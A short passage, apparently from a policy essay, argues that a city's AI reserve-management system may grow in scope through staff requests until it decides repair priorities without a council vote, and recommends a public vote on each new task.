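Keeping the system narrow may be harder than building it. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) expect AI to spread through financial authorities "by stealth", even if the authorities would rather be cautious. The reserve manager's role could grow in the same way. An engineer asks it to rank next year's repairs, a finance officer has it draft the contracts, and before long it is choosing whose street is repaired first, although no councillor voted for that. The city should therefore hold the same kind of public vote on each new task as it held on the original one.
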